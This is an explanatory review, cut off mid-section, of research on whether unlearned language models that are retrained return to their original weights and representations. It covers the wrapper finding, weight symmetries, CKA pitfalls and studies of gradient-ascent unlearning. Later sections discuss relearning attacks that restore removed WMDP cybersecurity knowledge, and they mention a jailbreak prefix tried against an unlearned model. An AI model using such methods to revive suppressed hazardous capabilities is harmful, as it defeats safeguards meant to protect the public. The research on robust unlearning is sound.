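# Whether relearned models return to their original weights and representations

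## What it would mean for a model to return

Relearning is brief further training that restores an ability that earlier training had suppressed. A language model that no longer answers questions on some subject may answer them again after a few hundred training steps, sometimes on seemingly harmless data. The recovered answers alone don't show whether the model has returned to its original state or become a different model that behaves like the original.

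A neural network turns an input into an output using a long list of numbers called weights, which set how strongly each unit in one layer affects the units in the next. Training sets the weights using gradient descent, an algorithm that repeatedly nudges them in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are on the training data. Once training stops, the weights stay fixed, but the activations, which are the values the units take while the network processes an input, vary with the input. The pattern of activations inside a layer is the network's representation of that input.

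Fine-tuning is further training of a trained network, usually on a smaller dataset and in smaller steps. Unlearning is training meant to remove the influence of chosen data, the forget set, while keeping performance on other data, the retain set. Unlearning is usually considered successful if the model behaves like one retrained from scratch without the forget set, a standard that *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) states formally.

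### Three checkpoints and four levels of match

Three checkpoints, or saved copies of a network's weights, matter here. The original model, with weights θ0, has the capability. The suppressed model, with weights θs, is the original model after unlearning, fine-tuning, editing or pruning has removed the behaviour. The revived model, with weights θr, is the suppressed model after further training has brought the behaviour back.

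A relearned model can match the original in its outputs, its representations, its mechanism or its weights. Outputs match when both models give the same answers to the same inputs. Representations match when the same inputs produce the same patterns of activation. Mechanisms match when the same parts of the network do the same work, so disabling a given attention head (a part that moves information between positions in a text) damages both models alike. Weights match when each weight has the same value in both models.

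Two models with identical weights also have identical representations and outputs, but models can match in outputs without matching in representations, or match in both without matching in weights. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) documents unlearned models whose outputs look right while their representations still differ from those of a retrained model. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) finds that the further a model's features were from the retrained model's, the more its behaviour differed from the retrained model's after light further training. Correcting the mismatch in features directly brought the later behaviour closer to the retrained model's, so the mismatch helped cause the difference in behaviour.

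A model's outputs can return while its representations move further, in some directions, from where they began. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found this in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a model on made-up biographies and then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people only. Recall of some of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered even though the old facts never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined. In a simplified version of the model, they traced the collapse to a shift that pushed all the old representations the same way, leaving their positions relative to one another mostly intact. Continued training undid the shift, and recall came back, but small displacements specific to each fact kept accumulating throughout.

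Comparing representations takes a few more steps, since a layer may have thousands of units. Each input gives one point in a space with one axis per unit, and a few thousand inputs give a cloud of points. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is most spread out, and each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that in real data a handful of these directions usually account for most of the spread. One can therefore compare two models by checking whether their leading components point the same way, or by computing a single similarity score such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which ignores rotations of the cloud.

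### The wrapper finding

The question in its present form draws heavily on *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, by Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023). They wanted to know whether fine-tuning deletes a capability or only hides it, so they built small models with capabilities they knew exactly. One was a transformer, the architecture behind language models, with about 3 million weights. They trained it on strings of letters from an artificial grammar, and its tasks included counting how often a given letter occurs. Then they fine-tuned it for 10,000 iterations to count only the letter b.

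The fine-tuning data contained a deliberate shortcut. In a chosen share of the strings, b occurred exactly once more than a, so a model that could already count a could get the count of b by adding one. In one setting, b was rare in the original training, every fine-tuning string contained the shortcut, and the learning rate (the size of each training step) was small. Accuracy at counting a then fell from 100% to 2.3% on strings without the shortcut, so judging by its behaviour, the model had lost that capability.

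The fine-tuned model's internals suggested that it had kept the ability to count "a". Deleting between 5 and 15 neurons restored much of that ability. Jain and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a quantity from a layer's activations. In most settings, the probes recovered the count of "a", with a pattern across layers similar to the pretrained model's. Fine-tuning had covered the capability with what they call a wrapper, a small, localized change that redirects the output of a computation that still runs underneath.

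They then trained the suppressed models on the original task again, which they called reverse fine-tuning. If the original training had included b often enough, the models counted a correctly again within 100 to 1,000 iterations. If it hadn't, they took about 3,000. The control, a model first trained to count b and then fine-tuned to count a, needed 4,500 iterations and a larger learning rate. Models recovered about as quickly when the suppression had deliberately trained them to give wrong counts.

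In a more realistic test, Jain and colleagues took models of 91 million weights that write children's stories and fine-tuned them to stop producing plot twists. During reverse fine-tuning, the loss on stories with twists dropped within 30 to 300 iterations to a level that a control model with no twists in its original training never reached. When measured by how many of the models' own stories contained twists, the suppressed model's advantage was temporary under one suppression method. It and the control both began with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 iterations, the suppressed model had twists in 56% and the control in 31%, but by 3,000 iterations the control was ahead, with 81% against 75%.

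The probing and pruning experiments compared the *suppressed* model with the pretrained one. For the revived model, Jain and colleagues report accuracy, loss and the share of stories with twists. For one family of tiny models, they also show attention maps, which display the tokens each position draws on. They don't report the distance between the revived and original weights, or the similarity between the two models' representations. They use "revival" to mean that the model performs the task again.

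The attention maps come from models compiled with Tracr, a tool that writes a known program directly into a model's weights. Reverse fine-tuning restored attention to the letter a after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01, but there was no revival after fine-tuning at 0.1. How completely a capability is removed therefore seems to depend on how aggressive the fine-tuning is. In the grammar models, the capability revived even after the largest learning rate Jain and colleagues tried, but the two families of models used different optimizers, so their learning rates are not comparable.

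### What a quick revival implies

Jain and colleagues argue that if a few steps bring a behaviour back, fine-tuning cannot have altered the capability in any meaningful way. For formal support they point to Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*. The relevant result covers simple models with a convex loss, one shaped like a bowl. After T steps of averaged stochastic gradient descent, the expected excess loss is at most

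(‖θstart − θ*‖² / c + cB²) / (2√T),

where c sets the learning rate, B limits the size of the gradients, and θ* is the solution closest to the starting point. A short distance to a solution therefore guarantees fast adaptation.

This support is weaker than it may appear. The formula is an upper bound, so a model that starts close to θ* will relearn quickly, but a model that relearns quickly did not necessarily start close, although Le Priol and colleagues found that the two go together in simulations. More importantly, θ* is whichever solution is nearest, so quick relearning is evidence that some good model lies near θs, but not that this model is θ0.

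If a small change to the weights revives a capability, that suggests the capability survived suppression, but it may also be evidence that the weights did not return to their original values. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the revived weights θr to the original weights θ0 is at least the distance from the suppressed weights θs to θ0 minus the distance from θs to θr. If suppression moved the weights by 10 units and revival moved them by 2, the revived model is at least 8 units from the original, whatever its outputs. A small revival therefore rules out a return in the weights unless the suppression was also a small movement.

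Stone and Jupp (2008) had already analysed the three checkpoints for linear networks in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*. They were interested in human memory, where relearning a few words of a lost language sometimes seems to bring back others. In their model, relearning moves the forgotten weights to the nearest point where the relearned associations hold (the orthogonal projection), which in general is not the original point. The effect on the associations left out of relearning depends on how the network forgot. Relearning one part improved the rest if the weights had drifted at random, but on average made it worse if they had shrunk towards zero. Two suppressed models with the same loss can therefore differ after relearning.

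### Why equal outputs do not fix the weights

A revived model could give exactly the original's answer to every possible input and still have very different weights, because many settings of the weights compute the same function.

The simplest way to change a network's weights without changing its output is to reorder its hidden units (the units between input and output). A layer of hidden units contributes a sum, Σ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), where wⱼ and bⱼ are the incoming weights and bias of unit j, aⱼ its outgoing weights, and σ a fixed nonlinear function. Swapping two units, along with their weights and biases, changes the order of the terms but not their sum. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! such orderings for a layer with d units, which is 3,628,800 for ten units.

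Some weights can also be rescaled without changing what the network computes. The common activation function ReLU returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying the input by any positive number α multiplies the output by α. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α therefore leaves the result unchanged; *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the formula. For example, a unit with no bias, one incoming weight of 1 and one outgoing weight of 1 computes the same thing as a unit with weights 10 and 0.1, though the two are about 9 units apart in weight space. Transformers allow a larger set of such changes. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that in an attention layer, the query weights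 can be transformed by any invertible matrix and the effect undone in the key weights.

Directions in weight space along which the loss barely changes are a likelier cause than reordering for the difference between a revived model and its original. Reordering is probably not the cause, because relearning starts from θs and moves in small steps, while swapping two units requires a jump. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, examined a network of 410,880 weights trained to classify small photographs. After they evened out the variance of the main input directions, about 900 directions in weight space accounted for almost all the strong curvature of the loss, and the loss was nearly flat along the other 410,000 or so. They attribute most of the flatness to symmetries like those above, which ReLU breaks only slightly,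 and a smaller part to features of the images that hardly vary.

Curvature describes only the immediate neighbourhood of a point, and a direction that is flat there might be steep a little further out. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) looked at larger distances by constructing regions of weight space in which a network's outputs on a given dataset stay constant or nearly so. In one small ReLU network, they could typically move about 300 times as far along directions within these regions as along generic ones before the outputs changed noticeably. Both studies used networks far smaller than a language model, but they show that a network can be far from its old weights and still produce nearly the same outputs, at least on the data checked.

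### A model with two weights

A model can recover nearly all of its performance while its weights end up only a little closer to their original values. A simple example is a linear model with two inputs, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The inputs are independent and have mean zero, with a variance of 1 for x₁ and only 0.01 for x₂. The original weights are (1, 1). Suppression sets them to (0, 0), and relearning then trains the model to reproduce the original model's outputs.

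If e₁ and e₂ are the errors in the two weights, the loss, defined as half the mean squared error, is ½(1 × e₁² + 0.01 × e₂²). Its slope along each weight is the variance of that weight's input times the weight's error. Gradient descent at rate 0.5 subtracts half the slope from each weight, so each step multiplies the weight's error by (1 − 0.5 × variance), which is 0.5 for w₁ and 0.995 for w₂.

| Steps | w₁ | w₂ | Loss | Distance to (1, 1) |
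|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.505 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.130 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.049 | 0.0045 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.394 | 0.0018 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.0000002 | 0.007 |

After ten steps the loss has fallen by 99%, so the capability would count as restored if judged by performance. But the distance to the original weights has fallen by only about a third, from 1.41 to 0.95, and nearly all of the remaining distance is in w₂. It takes 7 steps to bring w₁ within 1% of its original value and 919 steps to do the same for w₂.

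The leftover error is invisible only while the data stay the same, so a claim that the outputs match always refers to a particular set of inputs. If the variance of x₂ rose to 1, the suppressed model's loss would be 1.0 and the ten-step revived model's loss would be 0.45. The ten steps would then have repaired slightly more than half of the damage, compared with 99% in the earlier test.

The first principal component of the inputs in this example lies along x₁, which accounts for 99% of their variation, and the model recovers first in this direction. A network may also recover first along the directions in which its data vary most, though a two-weight example does not prove that it must. The example is also special because it has only one solution, and the model does return to it with enough steps. If x₂ never varied, the factor for w₂ would be 1, and training would never change w₂. The same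 happens in Stone and Jupp's networks, where relearning does not change the weights in any direction that the relearned data do not involve.

### Measuring a return

Weight-space distance is the straight-line distance between two models' weights, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. The distance means little by itself, because it grows with the size of the network and, as the rescaled unit showed, can be large between models that compute the same thing. Dividing the distance from θr to θ0 by the distance from θs to θ0 gives a more informative measure. A result of 0 means a full return, and 1 means that θr is no closer to θ0 than θs is. The two-weight model scores 0.67 after ten steps.

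The cosine between two updates measures how closely their directions match. Suppression changes the weights by u = θs − θ0 and relearning changes them by v = θr − θs. Their cosine is u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is −1 if relearning moves straight back along the path of suppression, 0 if it moves at right angles and 1 if it continues the same way. In the example, u is (−1, −1), v is about (0.999, 0.049), and the cosine is −0.74. The cosine doesn't measure length, so it can be −1 even if the model has moved only a tenth of the way back. In high dimensions, two random directions are almost exactly perpendicular. With 410,880 weights, their cosine is typically around 0.0016 in size, so even a value as small as −0.1 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. Linear mode connectivity is a further check, which tests whether the loss stays low all along the straight line between two models.

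Each of these figures needs a baseline. One baseline is the variation between random seeds, the numbers that fix a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) points out that networks trained on the same data from different starting points end up far apart in weight space while computing similar functions. The distance between independently trained networks is therefore a lenient baseline, because almost any fine-tuned model is closer than that to the model it was tuned from. A stricter baseline is to repeat the suppression and relearning under several seeds and measure how much the relearned models differ from one another. *Lost but not erased* (2026), a study of speech models that had switched from one language to another, computes its confidence intervals for relearning speed over seeds. When it transplants layers between models,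 it first retrains the connections where the layers join, so that a rotation of the representations is not mistaken for a real difference.

The original model given the same extra training is an equally necessary control. Relearning data rarely match the data that first produced the capability, and training on them would move the weights of any model, even one that had never lost the capability. If θr ends up 5 units from θ0, but the original model also moves 5 units under the same training, the distance alone is not a sign of lasting damage. In that case, it makes more sense to compare the relearned model with the further-trained original than with θ0.

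Testing whether anything survived suppression requires a comparison with a model that never had the capability, since that model may also learn it quickly. Jain and colleagues included such a model. *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, also includes one, comparing unlearned models with a model retrained without the forgotten class, after 50 training steps on 20 examples. Every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten class than the retrained model on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces. These results come from single runs, but without the retrained model, the recovery on digits could have been mistaken for evidence that knowledge had survived.

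## Language models made to forget and then retrained

Jain and colleagues examined the internals of their suppressed models closely but reported little about those of the revived ones. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025; final version at ICML 2026), Xu, Liu and colleagues compared all three checkpoints layer by layer, in language models with billions of weights. They conclude that unlearning can ruin a model's scores while leaving its representations largely intact, so brief retraining restores the scores. They also conclude that retraining fails if the representations have moved too far.

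### The models and the unlearning methods

The two main models were Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which have about 6 and 7 billion weights. Yi-6B was made to forget a collection of scientific papers and computer code from *Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models*, by Yao, Chien and colleagues (2024). Qwen-2.5-7B was made to forget mathematical problems. Some models received a single request to forget, and others received a series of up to 100, each applied to the model produced by the previous request.

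Xu and colleagues used six main unlearning methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. Two variants also protect performance on other data, either by training normally on the retain set or by penalizing departures from the original model's predictions there. Negative preference optimization (NPO) penalizes the model for assigning high probability to the forget set's text, and they ran it with and without the same retain-set penalty. The sixth method trains the model on the forget set with random labels in place of the true next tokens (words or pieces of words).

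For relearning, the suppressed model was usually trained on the whole forget set, the data it was supposed to forget. Other runs used retain data or unrelated text, in amounts up to the size of the forget set. The main score for Yi-6B is forget-set accuracy, the percentage of tokens in the forget set that the model predicts correctly.

### Movement along two directions

Xu and colleagues ran a set of probe inputs through the original model and found the first principal component of its activations at each layer. PCA similarity is the cosine between this component and the first principal component of the suppressed or relearned model's activations at the same layer.

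A value near 1 means the activations still vary most along the same line. A value near −1 means the same thing, because a principal component has no natural sign and c₁ and −c₁ describe the same line, though Xu and colleagues interpret it as a reversal of direction. The measure ignores all other components. It may also depend on very few inputs, since *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) finds that a small number of data points can dominate the first component in very deep or wide networks.

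PCA shift is about position. Let m₁ and m₂ be the average positions of the original model's activations along c₁ and c₂, and m₁′ and m₂′ the average positions of the other model's activations along the same two directions. The PCA shift of a layer is the point (m₁′ − m₁, m₂′), and the original model's point is (0, m₂). The mean PCA distance is the gap between these two points, averaged over all L layers:

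(1/L) Σ √((m₁′ − m₁)² + (m₂′ − m₂)²)

Most of the study's numerical evidence about representations is this distance, which covers only two directions in a layer that has thousands. It also compares only averages, so if half the inputs moved 10 units one way along c₁ and the other half moved 10 units the opposite way, the distance would be zero. In the model of Palit and colleagues, the distance could reflect the shift common to all the old facts if that shift had a component along c₁ or c₂, but the small displacements specific to each fact would largely cancel in the average.

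The distance also depends on how large a model's activations are. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with very large activations, one or two components can account for 50% to 90% of the variance in a layer, while in other models it takes hundreds. These differences may be why the distances Xu and colleagues report are not comparable between models. After gradient ascent, Qwen3-14B kept a forget-set accuracy of 75.2% at a distance of 25.88, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell to 0.1% at a distance of 1.79.

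### CKA and its weak response to small features

CKA uses all the directions in a layer, though not equally. Let X and Y hold two models' activations, with one row per input and one column per unit, after subtracting each column's average. The matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then contain the inner product of every pair of inputs, which describes how the inputs lie relative to one another. Linear CKA measures how well the two matrices align:

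CKA = tr(KL) / √(tr(K²) tr(L²))

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, by Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, showed that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear transformation cannot meaningfully compare layers that have more units than there are inputs. Of these transformations, CKA is unaffected only by rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. Because CKA subtracts the average activations, it also doesn't detect a shift common to all inputs. The mean PCA distance does detect such shifts, so it makes sense to report both.

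The trouble is that large features dominate the score. Suppose a layer has two features at right angles, with squared norms of 100 and 1, and unlearning deletes the second one completely. Then

CKA = (100 × 100) / (√(100² + 1²) × 100) = 0.99995.

If the forgotten knowledge depended on the second feature, a CKA of nearly 1 would be no evidence that the knowledge had survived. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) derives the general rule that CKA depends on the square of a component's variance. In the opposite experiment, *Geometric Stability* (2026) deletes only the largest component of an artificial representation, and CKA falls from 1 to 0.273.

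CKA can also miss large changes in trained networks. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt deleted principal components from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between models trained from different random seeds. CKA didn't reach that threshold until they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a linear probe for whether a sentence was positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. An older measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance, reached its threshold at about 85%. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeats the test on an image classifier and reports 99% for CKA.

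Xu and colleagues estimate that CKA falls in proportion to the relative change in K. *AttnDiff* (2026) proves a tighter bound, which is that CKA falls by at most 2ε² when the relative change is ε. A 10% change in K can therefore lower CKA by no more than 0.02, which would be hard to see on a plot running from 0 to 1. The standard CKA formula, which Xu and colleagues use, is also biased towards 1, even for unrelated random data, when a layer has many more units than there are inputs (*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, 2024).

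A low CKA is not conclusive either. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved that when two sets of representations are identical and there are many inputs, moving a single point far enough in one set brings CKA close to zero. That movement has no effect on the next layer if the layer's weights are at right angles to it. The researchers also trained networks to have high or low CKA values with little change in behaviour. Repeating the calculation but leaving out the units with the largest activations is a partial safeguard. *LastOPD* (2026) does this after finding that the most active unit in each of five models is 32 to 83 times as active as the median one.

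### Fisher information

The fourth measure concerns the weights. For a weight wᵢ, the Fisher information is the average over the probe inputs of

(∂ log p(y | x) / ∂wᵢ)²,

the squared slope of the log-probability that the model gives to the output y. A high value means that a small change in that weight would change the predictions a lot. Xu and colleagues plot a histogram of these values for each layer. After aggressive gradient ascent, the histograms for the middle and deep layers moved down by several orders of magnitude and stayed there after relearning. After milder unlearning, they moved back.

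A histogram can regain its old shape even if different weights now have the high values, so the recovered shape is weaker evidence of a return than it may seem. None of the four measures shows how far the weights moved, so the study is evidence only about outputs and representations.

### Gradient ascent at three learning rates

A single unlearning request did limited damage. With gradient ascent at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, Yi-6B's forget-set accuracy fell from 78.9% to 60.3%, and relearning raised it to 76.9%. In the single-request runs that Xu and colleagues plot, PCA similarity and CKA stayed close to 1 in nearly all layers throughout.

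After 100 requests, the outcome depended on the learning rate. The distances below are averages over four random seeds, each with the requests in a different order. The last column shows the distance after relearning divided by the distance before it.

| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | Distance after unlearning | Distance after relearning | Share of distance left |
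|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.62 | 2.11 | 22% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.52 | 1.37 | 12% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.05% | 2.1% | 133.20 | 104.58 | 79% |

At the two lower rates, the model recovered its accuracy and most of its average position along the two directions, but at the highest rate it recovered neither. All three models were close to useless after unlearning, so accuracy alone was a poor predictor of which would recover, whereas the distances already differed by a factor of more than ten.

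With four seeds, the estimates are very uncertain. At a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the 95% confidence interval is 1.67 to 21.37 before relearning and 0.19 to 2.55 after it. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, the two intervals overlap almost entirely, so the fall from 133.20 to 104.58 may be noise. The difference between the lower rates and the highest is much too large to be noise.

The distance of 1.37 that remains after relearning is hard to interpret because Xu and colleagues report no run that trains the original model on the relearning data. Without that control, the distance could reflect damage that relearning did not repair, the ordinary effect of more training, or both.

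### What the recovered accuracy consists of

Yao and colleagues lacked the resources to retrain a language model without the forget set, so they estimated how well such a model would do by testing the existing one on new text of the same kind. It correctly predicted 68.98% of tokens in unseen scientific papers and 69.02% in papers from its training data. For code, it predicted 72.91% of tokens in unseen text and 80.65% in text from its training data. Most of its accuracy on the forget set therefore comes from a general ability to predict scientific prose and code, so a forget-set accuracy of 80% doesn't mean that the model remembers 80% of the forgotten texts.

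By this standard, a model that had forgotten only the chosen texts would still score around 70%. A score of 9.1% is a sign that unlearning broke the model's general command of language. Accuracy on the retain set confirms this, since it fell from 65.5% to 6.2% and then recovered to 65.0%. Relearning mostly restored general ability. The study did not include a model retrained without the forget set, and relearning used the forgotten texts, so it can't distinguish memories of those texts that survived unlearning from newly learned ones.

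There is much better evidence that general abilities survived unlearning. In the run at 5 × 10⁻⁶, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, fell from 39.6% to zero and returned to 39.9% after relearning on scientific papers and code. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, fell from 73.1% to 19.6% and returned to 70.2%. Brief training on papers and code is very unlikely to have taught both skills from scratch, so the suppressed model must have kept most of what it needed for them.

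In a similar run at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶, Xu and colleagues found that relearning restored accuracy to 78.2%. They also tried to recover the abilities without retraining, by paraphrasing the inputs, adding a jailbreak prefix (text meant to get around a model's restrictions), giving the model five examples from the forget set, and storing the weights at lower precision. None of these raised accuracy above 0.03%.

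### Four regimes of forgetting

Xu and colleagues classify forgetting by two questions, whether relearning restores the score and whether the damage extends beyond the forget set. If E is a model's score on a task, forgetting is reversible when

E(θs) ≪ E(θr) ≈ E(θ0)

and irreversible when

E(θs) ≈ E(θr) ≪ E(θ0).

Forgetting is catastrophic when performance collapses generally. The table shows the accuracy of the original, suppressed and relearned models in one Yi-6B run for each combination.

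| Regime | Run | Forget-set accuracy | Retain-set accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, not catastrophic | Gradient ascent, 1 request, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 78.9 → 60.3 → 76.9% | 65.5 → 50.9 → 65.5% |
| Reversible, catastrophic | Gradient ascent, 100 requests, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 78.9 → 9.1 → 80.0% | 65.5 → 6.2 → 65.0% |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | Gradient ascent, 100 requests, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 78.9 → 0.0 → 2.1% | 65.5 → 0.0 → 1.8% |
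| Irreversible, not catastrophic | WAGLE, 50 requests, 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 78.9 → 27.8 → 31.5% | 65.5 → 51.4 → 53.5% |

These definitions are based only on scores, so "reversible" does not necessarily mean that the representations returned. They also don't cover every outcome. After 100 requests at 3 × 10⁻⁵, NPO left accuracy at 37.8% and relearning raised it to 57.0%, which is neither a full recovery nor a failure to recover. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that precise thresholds are hard to set.

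Their explanation treats unlearning as a change Eᵢ to the weights Wᵢ of each layer. Multiplying out the layers of the changed network gives terms that contain one Eᵢ, terms that contain two, and so on. The terms with a single Eᵢ dominate if the changes are small, but the others dominate if the changes are large and spread over many layers. For example, in a chain of 32 layers that each multiply their input by a fixed number, raising every factor by 1% raises the output by 37%, and the single-change terms account for 32 of those percentage points. Raising every factor by 10% raises the output by about 2,000%, and the single-change terms account for only 320 points.

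Accuracy can collapse well before the representations do, since a slight change near the output may be enough to alter which token scores highest. The earlier layers would then work much as before, as in the wrapper finding of Jain and colleagues.

The argument makes it plausible that aggressive unlearning distorts representations out of proportion to the size of the weight changes. It doesn't show that the distortion is irreversible, because the terms describe how far the network has moved, not how hard it is to train it back.

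Relearning itself may also have caused some of the apparent irreversibility at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. Xu and colleagues list each relearned model under the same learning rate as its unlearning run, and at this rate relearning made some models worse. After six requests using gradient ascent with training on the retain set, Yi-6B had a forget-set accuracy of 77.0%. Relearning on the forget set lowered it to 61.6%, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 37.8% to 7.3%. Giving the original model the same relearning training would test whether relearning caused the damage, as would retraining the collapsed models more gently.

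### Scores above the original

In several runs, the relearned model scored higher than the original on the forget set. The highest accuracy, 83.8% compared with 78.9% originally, came after 100 requests using NPO with the penalty on the retain set. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning can act as regularization, strengthening features associated with the forgotten data that relearning can then use.

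A simpler explanation is that the model had more training on those texts. At 3 × 10⁻⁶, the same method had hardly suppressed anything, leaving forget-set accuracy at 78.8%, yet relearning raised it to 83.8%. Gradient ascent with training on the retain set also left accuracy at 78.8%, and relearning raised it to 81.8%. These two models are the study's closest equivalent to an original model trained on the relearning data, and both improved despite having almost nothing to recover. Their retain-set accuracy did not improve, which is consistent with memorizing the forget set rather than forming better features in general.

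NPO at 5 × 10⁻⁶ raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 9.0% to 24.1%, and relearning lowered it to 16.5%. NPO was meant to remove mathematical knowledge and is unlikely to have added any, so the score may partly reflect something else, such as whether the model puts its answers in the expected format.

### Targeted forgetting that seemed permanent

None of the main experiments produced forgetting that was both lasting and confined to the forget set. Xu and colleagues report that retraining on even 10% of the forget set was enough to restore performance. They came closer to lasting, confined forgetting by combining gradient ascent and training on the retain set with WAGLE, a technique that updates only the most influential weights.

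After 50 requests at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, relearning on half of the retain set raised forget-set accuracy only from 37.8% to 46.9%. At 4 × 10⁻⁵, relearning on unrelated text raised it from 27.8% to 31.5%, and the mean PCA distance on the forget set fell only from 26.02 to 24.56. The distance on the retain set was only about 8. Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3-8B also gained only about 5 and 7 points from relearning on unrelated text.

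None of these runs relearned on the forget set, and the choice of data greatly affects the result. Xu and colleagues showed this with a model that plain gradient ascent had reduced to 0% accuracy, at a distance of 31.66. The table gives its accuracy after relearning on different kinds and amounts of data, with the mean PCA distance in brackets.

| Amount, relative to the forget set | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
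|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% (8.49) | 0.05% (30.57) | 0.02% (31.02) |
| 30% | 75.8% (6.42) | 11.2% (25.48) | 6.5% (27.74) |
| 60% | 77.1% (4.31) | 45.2% (14.69) | 38.8% (17.51) |
| 100% | 79.2% (2.16) | 75.9% (7.51) | 65.7% (9.14) |

The forget set in this experiment contained 100 requests, so if the requests were of similar size, the WAGLE models were retrained on about as much data as the 25% and 50% levels here. With that little retain data or unrelated text, the plain gradient ascent model would also have looked largely irreversible, even though a tenth of the forget set restored most of its accuracy. The WAGLE results are therefore weak evidence that the forgetting is permanent. The damage also extended beyond the forget set, since retain-set accuracy was still 12 points below the original after relearning on unrelated text. Forget-set accuracy was about 30%, far below the roughly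 70% that Yao and colleagues' estimates would suggest for a model that had never seen the texts.

### How well distance tracks recovery

In the table above, accuracy closely tracks distance regardless of the data used for relearning. Relearning on a tenth of the forget set and on the full amount of unrelated text gave nearly the same accuracy (67.3% and 65.7%) at nearly the same distance (8.49 and 9.14). Xu and colleagues limit their claim about prediction to a fixed protocol, with the same data source and a bounded amount of relearning. Their evidence is good within those limits.

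The relationship weakens when the data change. Xu and colleagues also had Yi-6B unlearn and relearn TOFU, a collection of questions about invented authors. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, the distance was 11.96 after unlearning, and relearning reduced it only to 11.02. On papers and code, the model had recovered from a similar distance of 11.52.

It also weakens when the unlearning method changes. RMU pushes the representations of forget-set inputs towards a random target. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, it cut Yi-6B's retain-set accuracy from 65.5% to 5.1%, and relearning brought it back to 56.8%. The mean PCA distance on the retain set fell only from 24.60 to 17.90, leaving nearly three quarters of the displacement in place. Performance can therefore largely return without the representations doing so, even along the two directions the study measures.

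## Which directions in the activations come back

Xu and colleagues tracked the average position of a model's activations along two directions per layer. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) followed many principal components through unlearning and relearning, and found that activations return almost fully along the directions in which they vary most and much less along the others.

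### The experiment

The main model was Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. Each layer contains an MLP, a block that processes every token separately. Xiao and colleagues recorded the MLP's 4,096 outputs for each token of the forget set and found the principal components of the original model's outputs. They then measured all three checkpoints along those directions, because components computed separately for each checkpoint can differ arbitrarily in sign.

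The forget set for this analysis came from WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. It contained three short statements of the relevant fact for each of 203 cybersecurity questions. The model unlearned all the facts, relearned 80% of them over 100 passes through the data, and then answered the roughly 41 questions about the other 20%. Accuracy is the average probability the model assigns to the correct option, so guessing scores about 25%.

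Since the relearning data leave out the tested facts, recovered answers are better evidence of surviving knowledge than in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Some of the recovery may still be guesswork. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) reports that the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the WMDP cybersecurity questions on which relearning raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the other questions.

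### Change ratio and recovery ratio

Let h₀, hₛ and hᵣ be the activations of the original, suppressed and revived models for the same token, and let vₖ be the kth principal component. Unlearning moves the activation along this component by (hₛ − h₀)·vₖ. The change ratio measures how large this movement is relative to the movement along the other components, using squared displacements averaged over the forget set. The recovery ratio is the share of the movement that relearning reverses:

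(hₛ − hᵣ)·vₖ / (hₛ − h₀)·vₖ

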